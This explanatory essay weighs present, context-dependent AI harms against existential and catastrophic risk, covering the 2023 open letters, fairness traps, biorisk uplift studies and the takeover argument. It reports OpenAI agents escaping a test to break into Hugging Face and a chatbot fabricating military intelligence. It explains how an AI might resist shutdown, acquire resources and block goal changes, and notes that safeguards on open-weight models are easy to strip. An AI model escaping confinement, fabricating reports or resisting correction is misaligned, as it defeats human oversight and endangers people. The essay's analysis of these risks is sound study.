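# Is the focus on existential risk from AI misplaced? Harms in context and catastrophic risk

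## What the two sides disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and politicians have argued about how much weight that possibility deserves compared with the harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, propaganda and lost jobs. Critics call the focus on extinction misplaced, but they mean different things by this, and some of them also fear very large disasters.

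Both sides can use the same case to support their view. A facial recognition system matched Randal Quran Reid, of Atlanta, to a theft of purses in a state he had never visited, and he spent nearly a week in jail. If the fault lay with a tool in one police office, the case raises local questions about how often the software errs, who checked the match, and what a man in Reid's position can do about it. In 2023 The Boston Globe printed Reid's photograph with an essay that supports a wider reading. In it, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, philosophers on fellowships at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued that companies have an incentive to build and release AI in their own interest rather than everyone else's. In their view, this incentive has led to today's intrusive and discriminatory systems and would also be behind any threat to civilization. They did not discuss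 Reid's arrest, but by their argument it was an early, small-scale example of a failure that more capable systems could extend to everybody.

Observers disagreed in much the same way about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blaming the people who had failed to make the test safe.

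### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The clearest example is an AI system that escapes control and kills everyone. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow would also qualify, even if nobody died. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or the collapse of vital systems, that humanity could survive. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed one person in ten, some 800 million people would die, but more than seven billion would survive. Much of the disagreement is about how large the step is from catastrophic to existential harm. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which relays the views of contributors to MIT Technology Review, lists credible ways AI could lead to deaths through cyberattacks, weapons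 and disease but treats extinction as highly uncertain.

A systemic risk is a risk that failures or effects will spread through connected institutions and do more harm overall than you would expect from looking at each institution separately. If a hundred banks use the same AI model to decide when to sell assets, one error in the model can make them all sell on the same morning, and the falling prices then hurt banks that never used it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term accumulative risk for the risk that many smaller harms will gradually weaken a society's resilience and lead to catastrophe. For instance, years of fraud and forged news might leave a country unable to organise its response to an epidemic.

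A harm is contextual if its occurrence and size depend mainly on where an AI system is used, who uses it and what safeguards are in place. Reid's arrest is an example. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, the same false match would have put a stranger in somebody's album. The deployment context made the difference: the task, the users, the affected people, the institution and its incentives, and the means of appeal. A contextual harm can also be catastrophic, because "catastrophic" refers to a harm's size and not to what it depends on. A chatbot's wrong answer that loses a schoolboy a mark might devastate a region if it were given in the control room of a nuclear plant.

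Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as a single system that could draft contracts, plan chemistry experiments and learn bookkeeping as well as a trained person does. Some writers set the bar higher. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence in all domains. Two people can therefore agree about what existing machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

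Consciousness is the capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling the pain of a burn. Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out steps toward a goal with little human direction, whether or not anything is felt. A program that receives the instruction to arrange a trip, compares flights, pays for one and tries another airline when the payment fails has some agency, and nobody needs to suppose that it minds the delay. Public argument often runs the two together. The sceptics who wrote the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* give little credence to conscious machines, yet they hold that software need be neither autonomous nor self-aware to do terrible damage. (The "p(doom)" of their title is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster.)

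### Three meanings of "misplaced"

A critic who calls the focus on extinction misplaced may mean that extinction from AI is too unlikely to deserve it. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND, said forecasts of extinction are better understood as "prophecies". In remarks reproduced in the Los Angeles Times column, he said every one of them contains untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Checking whether extinction is too unlikely to deserve the focus requires examining those events one at a time.

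Other critics argue that extinction gets too much public attention, money or lawmaking, whatever its probability. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School takes this position, according to *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). The argument usually rests on what may be called the distraction claim, that attention to AI extinction reduces the attention, money or lawmaking given to present harms. To establish this, critics who count headlines about doom must also show that present harms would otherwise have received the attention, which is harder.

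The remaining claim is that extinction is the wrong frame for analysing what AI does to people. Philip Ball, a science writer, says in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists treat its employees as the natural experts on its consequences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, propose thinking of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than as a separate species. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, interviewed in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), concentrates on labour, and specifically on who directs the machine and whom it directs. No probability of extinction, high or low, could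 settle this dispute, which has to be judged by whether a frame helps people find causes and remedies that they would miss with its rivals.

A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accept that recent progress may have raised the probability that a future system wipes out humanity, but deny that preventing this is a global priority. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, accepts the claims about likelihood and attention but still treats extinction as a fair question. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030 and thinks that a decade of doom talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. He objects that none of the believers has worked out how a hostile superintelligence,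 meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would manage to kill everyone. A writer in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes nearly the opposite position. He ridicules the percentages because nobody has a framework for assigning them, but advises readers not to dismiss the warnings.

It is also possible to think extinction very unlikely and still under-studied. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can multiply it by a world population of eight billion and arrive at an expected loss of eight million lives:

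0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

Those figures seem to justify a good deal of attention, even from someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. People also disagree about whether such a calculation should guide policy when its first number is a guess.

### The letters of 2023 and the return of the dispute

The current dispute took shape around *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March,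 and the total has since passed 31,000.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause asked whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and also whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It called for audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. But the pause did not cover systems that companies had already put on the market, as the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains.

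The first work cited in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models, programs that learn from vast collections of text to produce text. Its four authors did not want to be associated with the campaign. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

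Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper replied jointly on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded. They argued that the harms of AI come from the actions of the people and corporations that deploy it. Talk of "powerful digital minds", they wrote, leads the public to trust the output of chatbots too readily and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They traced such talk to longtermism, a school of ethics that gives great moral weight to the far future. They focused instead on the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

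DAIR's reply says the signatories addressed none of the ongoing harms. That is an overstatement, because their letter calls for watermarks, which the reply itself welcomes. The reply is right that the letter contains nothing about exploited workers or data taken without consent.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, but leaders at Meta did not. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a short preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should make this easier.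 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people already felt, but the signed statement did not include that point.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published their reply the same day. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depends on some scientific advance that nobody can foresee, they said, harms already under way are more urgent and should come first. They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do any given damage well before a rogue AI could, and that the rules the companies proposed would strengthen those companies.

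The dilemma leaves out a possibility that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had raised in the press release with the example of COVID-19. A danger may be years away and still require work now if the safeguards take years to build. Lazar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want institutions that can handle new risks as well as existing ones, but they don't want the extreme cases to dominate.

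The argument returned to the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Many of the replies resembled those made in 2023. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, had already said in May that company warnings distract from environmental damage and exploited labour, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Gebru has since made a similar case on CNN. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises her argument that the focus on hypothetical future machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power. The evidence had changed more than the positions. In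 2023 both sides were arguing about systems that did not yet exist, but by autumn 2026 they had real break-ins by AI agents to interpret.

### The camps, and where they cross

People at one end expect catastrophe unless development stops. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that holds this view, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Hubinger and others inside the companies share much of this fear but continue to build AI. Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell work on present harms and on who holds power over the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the "normal technology" view. Marcus and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, doubt the takeover scenario on technical grounds.

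*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts the positions differently. Its chart rates people on how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take bottlenecks, the laws, habits and organisations that slow a technology's effects. Many company heads score high on transformation and low on bottlenecks. So do some of their fiercest opponents, who also expect AI to sweep institutions aside and want to slow it for that reason. Defenders of existing professions and rules are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves where both scores are high. They drew the chart to launch their own research organisation, and it has no axis for who owns the systems, which is the chief concern of Gebru and her colleagues.

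People who doubt that AI will cause extinction often still fear that it will cause a catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who once worked on safety at OpenAI, criticises talk of extinction for lacking measurable evidence. She also warns, in an interview relayed in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, that using AI models in the operation of nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. In the same TVW report, he names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because people will get nearly everything they read through AI.

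Some people and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk also warn about other harms. Bengio, who signed the Statement on AI Risk, warns in the Mediafax article about the concentration of technological power. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter calling for three American policies against both current and future harms. In 2026 the institute published a declaration against replacing people at work and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who held fellowships at the organisation that released the Statement on AI Risk, criticised Hinton in The Boston Globe for telling CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over.

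## The case that harm depends on where and how AI is used

The case for concentrating on contextual harm usually goes something like this:

1. The same AI model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.
2. Since the model is the same in both settings, the difference must come from the deployment context.
3. So people should assess the risk, and reduce it, in the deployment context.

The opening premise, that the same error can do different harm in different settings, is easy to accept. A translation program that confuses two words will puzzle a tourist reading a menu, and it may injure a patient reading a pill bottle label. The next step, that the difference comes from the setting, also seems right if nothing else has changed. But by the same reasoning, a difference can come from the model. If a benefits office keeps the same staff and setup but replaces a program that gets 2%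 of claims wrong with one that gets 20% wrong, there will be ten times as many mistakes. The conclusion therefore needs a further reason to think that changing the setting works better, or costs less, than changing the model. Laws that regulate uses of AI instead of models depend on the same assumption.

### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, in cases of deliberate misuse, a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should look at the attached file. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a company would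 have to stop it from writing emails at all.

The harm from disinformation also depends on how a model's output is used. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

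They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want developers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. A collaboration they took part in found that openly released models added little risk when used to search for software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent.

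The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It also allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them in any setting. The authors admit that their preferred defences burden everyone else. Once anyone can generate a realistic photograph, for instance, we all need other ways to check whether something happened.

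Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or deployment context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that models should always refuse some requests. Cullen and they mostly disagree about how many such exceptions there should be.

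### Why a fair program can produce unfair results

Many harms occur without misuse, while the people running the system are trying to do their jobs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, explain how software developers can miss these harms. Computer scientists learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, a habit called abstraction. Researchers had been taking the same approach to making programs fair. Selbst and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because they argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and labour markets, of which the program is only one part. They describe five "traps" that the error creates.

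The framing trap is to evaluate a program without considering the people who act on its output. Some American courts use a program that gives judges a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Suppose the program marks 20 of every 100 white defendants and 20 of every 100 black defendants as high risk. If a judge jails all the high-scoring black defendants but only half of the high-scoring white ones, she jails 20 of every 100 black defendants and 10 of every 100 white defendants, even though the program treats the groups equally.

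The portability trap is the assumption that a program that works in one setting will work in another. Programmers value code they can reuse, so the same method may be used to predict loan defaults, bad employees and repeat offenders. Even two courts may differ enough that a tool that works in one fails in the other.

The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as the whole of what fairness means. Journalists at ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had different error rates for different racial groups. Its maker answered that it was equally accurate for both groups. People cannot use mathematics to choose between conflicting definitions like these, so they have to consider the effects of each kind of error. If a hiring program wrongly rejects someone, that person loses the chance at the job, but if it wrongly accepts someone, the employer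 conducts an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, a wrong prediction of danger can keep a person locked up.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how the people in an institution change after it adopts a program. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and they may start to care more about dangerousness, which it measures, than about rehabilitation, which it doesn't. Predictions can also change the behaviour they predict. The solutionism trap is starting from the technology without asking whether the institution needed it.

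### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Selbst and colleagues analyse concepts and do not estimate how much harm the traps cause. One way to put numbers on the setting is the formula that Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies to AI:

R = H × E × V

R is the risk, or expected loss. H is the hazard, the probability that a harmful event happens. E is the exposure, the value of what the event could damage. V is the vulnerability, the share of that value that would be lost if the event happened.

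Suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide one million claims a year, and the program gets 2% of them wrong. With no safeguards, the office makes

0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 wrong decisions.

Now suppose officials review the decisions and catch 95% of the mistakes. Only 5% get through, so the vulnerability is 0.05:

0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 1,000.

Without review, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.1% to get the same result. Comparisons like this make people want to work on the setting. But if an official spends ten minutes on each claim, reviewing a million claims takes about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for a hundred people, and the office may well have bought the program to avoid paying them. The 95% is also optimistic if the reviewers trust the program. If they catch only half of its mistakes, 10,000 people still get the wrong decision.

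A fairly reliable system with many users can do more damage than a bad one with few, because more people are exposed to its failures. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that accidents such as harmful health advice from chatbots are likely to increase with the number of users.

Context and capability carry equal weight in the formula. Halving the program's error rate reduces the risk by as much as halving the share of errors that get past the reviewers. Someone who wants to concentrate on context has to show that exposure and vulnerability vary more from place to place than the hazard does, or are easier to change.

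### Documented cases

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud over childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a program that scored claims for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official checked the highest-scoring claims but received no information about why the program had picked them. The authority could then demand a whole year's benefit back over something as small as a missing signature, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

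Human review gave families little protection. It is harder to say how much of the harm the program caused. The harsh repayment rule was older than the program, and officials also pursued the customers of entire childcare agencies on suspicion. A parent selected by an official would have faced the same demand for money. The scandal is strong evidence that an institution can ruin families over small errors, but it shows less clearly how much AI added to the harm.

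Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). They used the records of 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The software accurately predicted how much each patient's care would cost, about equally well for both groups. The hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need, but black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had worse access to care.

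Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An insurer that only wanted to forecast next year's bills could have used the same scores without this problem, so the case fits the argument that harm depends on context. But the remedy was to change the model. When the researchers and the manufacturer made it predict a combination of cost and health, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. Asking a doctor to review each score would probably have helped much less, because no single score looked wrong.

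In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot fabricated a claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), which relays a CNN report, the military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials looked into the analyst's report and cancelled the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode almost started a war.

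Jacobin, citing Bloomberg, gives another example of harm from military AI. Staff at US Central Command fed intelligence about targets in Iran into Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir. This reduced hours of work to a few minutes, and the staff assumed Maven would catch any errors. It did not, and a strike killed scores of schoolgirls. Both accounts come from the press and concern secret operations, and Jacobin is a socialist magazine arguing against the rush to adopt AI, so some details may be wrong. If the accounts are right, the main difference between the two cases was that somebody checked the report about the ship in time.

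The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* objects to harm from AI that does just what its users want, which checking for errors would not prevent. Its example is Lavender, a tool that the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 the Israeli military had used to list people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, the military used other software to learn when these people had gone home, then bombed them there with their families. The military has denied using AI to identify militants. If Abraham is right, a more accurate Lavender would not have saved the families, because the military's policy was to bomb people at home.

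### What incident counts can and cannot measure

Reports of AI incidents are increasing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives figures from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Booth (2026) describes the database in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The Help Net Security article also cites a separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

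Both projects rely on the news, so their totals can rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. The totals alone don't distinguish between these causes. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The editors' work also affects the numbers. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and 148 between May and July. But Atherton explains that some of the later entries, including a large group from Kosovo, came from working through older reporting. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that its totals may differ from the latest ones.

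Slow harms are probably missing from such lists because journalists usually need an event to report. A black patient at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no way of knowing that a white patient who was no sicker had received extra care. The researchers found the pattern only by comparing almost 50,000 people.

The lists are also a poor guide to very rare harms. Suppose that in every year from 2012 to 2025 there was one chance in 200 that AI would cause a global catastrophe. The probability of getting through all 14 years without one would be

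0.995¹⁴ ≈ 0.93.

So the database would probably contain no catastrophe, even though most people would consider a risk of one in 200 each year intolerable. It would look the same if the risk were zero. Hundreds of entries about present harms are good evidence that those harms exist, but the lack of an entry for a catastrophe is very weak evidence about how likely one is.

### Biological weapons as a test

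The argument that harm depends on context is weakest when the harm could spread far beyond the place where someone used the AI. A person planning a biological attack chooses his own deployment context. Nobody reviews his work, and his victims have nowhere to appeal. If the disease is contagious, the whole world's population is exposed, and its vulnerability depends on things like vaccines and hospitals, not on where he used the AI. The remaining question is how much AI increases the probability of a successful attack.

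Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adds little to the risk of biological attack by supplying information, since much of that information is already online. They say the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the weapon. They add that most questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped an attacker.

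Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, agrees that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path. But in the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she also describes tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Her team found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Once somebody has downloaded such a model, the developer can no longer control where or how it is used.

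Computer-based tests suggest that AI could help novices substantially. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biological weapons. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that the experts attempted.

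Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage would hold in a laboratory, which requires other skills. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to request.

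The main outcome, set in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI has no effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

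The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

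Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A combined analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers devised after seeing the low completion rates, estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a slight disadvantage is also possible.

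Modest gains can matter when an attacker has to complete several tasks in a row. If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the overall chance rises to 21.6%, an increase of nearly three quarters. The trial did not find such an increase, but it was too small to rule one out.

Models that do so well on tests may have helped so little for two reasons. The first is that laboratory work may depend on skills that are hard to learn from text, which fits with participants in both groups rating YouTube the most helpful resource. The second is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A later analysis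 of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, also found frequent mistakes. Better chatbots will probably help novices if they failed because the advice was wrong, but may not help much if they failed mainly because they lacked practical skill.

The age of the models therefore matters. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only in August 2025. The companies have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their participants were also novices, so the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. On the other hand, it gave participants a working laboratory and did not test whether they could acquire the materials, as a real attacker would have to.

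The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model's score on a biology test is a poor measure of danger. It gives much less support to leaving capability out of the assessment. Benthall goes further, arguing that the direct hazard in these scenarios is the virus and that AI only makes it cheaper to produce or makes it arrive sooner. He would therefore put more effort into epidemiology and public health. That seems sensible whatever one thinks about AI, but making a virus cheaper to produce also changes who can make one.

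Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do want to rarely have the necessary expertise. To see why this matters, suppose that one person in a million would like to release a deadly virus and one in 10,000 is able to, and that the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, the expected number with both the wish and the ability is

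8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.8.

If ten times as many people could do it with AI, the number would be eight. The figures are invented, but they show that a change in capability can matter even if people's motives and institutions' safeguards stay the same.

Guerra's team recommends several layers of defence, only one of which restricts what models and their users can do. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, authorities can monitor for early signs of misuse, and governments can prepare to respond quickly and trace an attacker. Most of this happens outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want. But the defences have to work against people who will avoid any institution that tries to supervise them, which makes the task quite different from reforming a benefits office.

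### Cyberattacks

Defenders against cyberattacks can often use the same tools as the attackers. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief exploit it or help the bank repair it first. This is one reason to expect the setting to matter a great deal. If two companies run the same faulty software, the one that installs the repair the same day is much safer than the one that waits months.

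However, Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that open models added little risk here dates from early 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident counts against a simple version of the argument from context, since the agents were supposed to be confined to a test. Melanie Mitchell's complaint about the people who failed to make the test safe is still fair. But a weaker system might never have got out of the same badly secured test, so how much security a test needs depends partly on what the model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are consistent with this. They want independent testers to find out when AI becomes able to carry out an entire cyberattack, from choosing a victim to hiding the evidence, so that defenders have time to prepare.

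## The case that extinction is too unlikely or too uncertain to guide policy

A terrorist with a virus and a thief with a hacking program are people with their own reasons for doing harm. The best-known argument for existential risk needs neither of them, because it concerns AI systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. It has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in most areas that matter, including planning, persuasion and science.
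2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. We may fail to keep control of them.
4. The loss may be permanent.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind these premises. The first draws on I. J. Good's 1965 idea that an AI able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving itself, so its abilities might grow very quickly. The second rests on the difficulty of saying exactly what we want, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

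The reasoning for the third premise is that some things are useful whatever your goal is. An AI that runs a factory can't meet its production target if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on whether it makes shoes or paper clips. It has similar reasons to acquire money and computers, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. When its owners notice they specified the wrong target and try to correct it, the AI may resist. If it plans better than they do by then, they may never regain control, which is the fourth premise.

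Each premise says only that something may happen, and all four have to hold. Suppose you give each an even chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance of the whole sequence is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. If you give each premise one chance in ten, the result is one in 10,000. So a sceptic can arrive at a small number by doubting every premise a little, without refuting any of them. But getting to zero requires certainty that at least one of them is false.

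### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in a December 2025 article in the Journal of Cyber Policy that fear of extinction by AGI rests on three fallacies. He calls them unlimited generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence.

Unlimited generality is the assumption that a machine's competence can extend to every kind of task. There is good reason to doubt this, because skill at one task often fails to carry over to another. A program that proves theorems may be very bad at running a shop. But the argument for existential risk can be made without this assumption. An AI that was excellent at planning, hacking and persuading people might be dangerous even if it could never do many ordinary tasks, such as cooking a meal. Mueller's objection therefore works against people who infer danger from the word "general",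 but less well against people who name the particular abilities they fear.

One objection is that the argument for extinction risk anthropomorphizes AI by assuming that machines would have human motives, such as a wish to survive or dominate, which they did not evolve to have. The usual reply is the factory example, in which the AI resists being switched off because staying on helps it meet its target. It doesn't need to fear death or feel anything. The example shows that the argument doesn't depend on human-like desires, but it doesn't show that real systems will pursue their targets so single-mindedly, which depends on how companies train them.

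Sceptics can also make the mistake of assuming that a machine will be like us. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. But assuming that a machine will share our conscience is no more justified than assuming that it will share our appetites.

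Omnipotence is the assumption that enough intelligence brings unlimited power over the physical world. The objection to it seems the most serious of the three. A brilliant chemist in a locked room can work out how to make a poison, but she can't make any without ingredients and equipment. Defenders of the assumption reply that an AI could earn money by trading, hire or deceive people, and break into computers that control machinery. These are real ways of gaining power, but whether they would give an AI enough power to kill everybody depends on details that both sides often leave out.

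### What it would take to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted a disaster as extinction only if it left no survivors.

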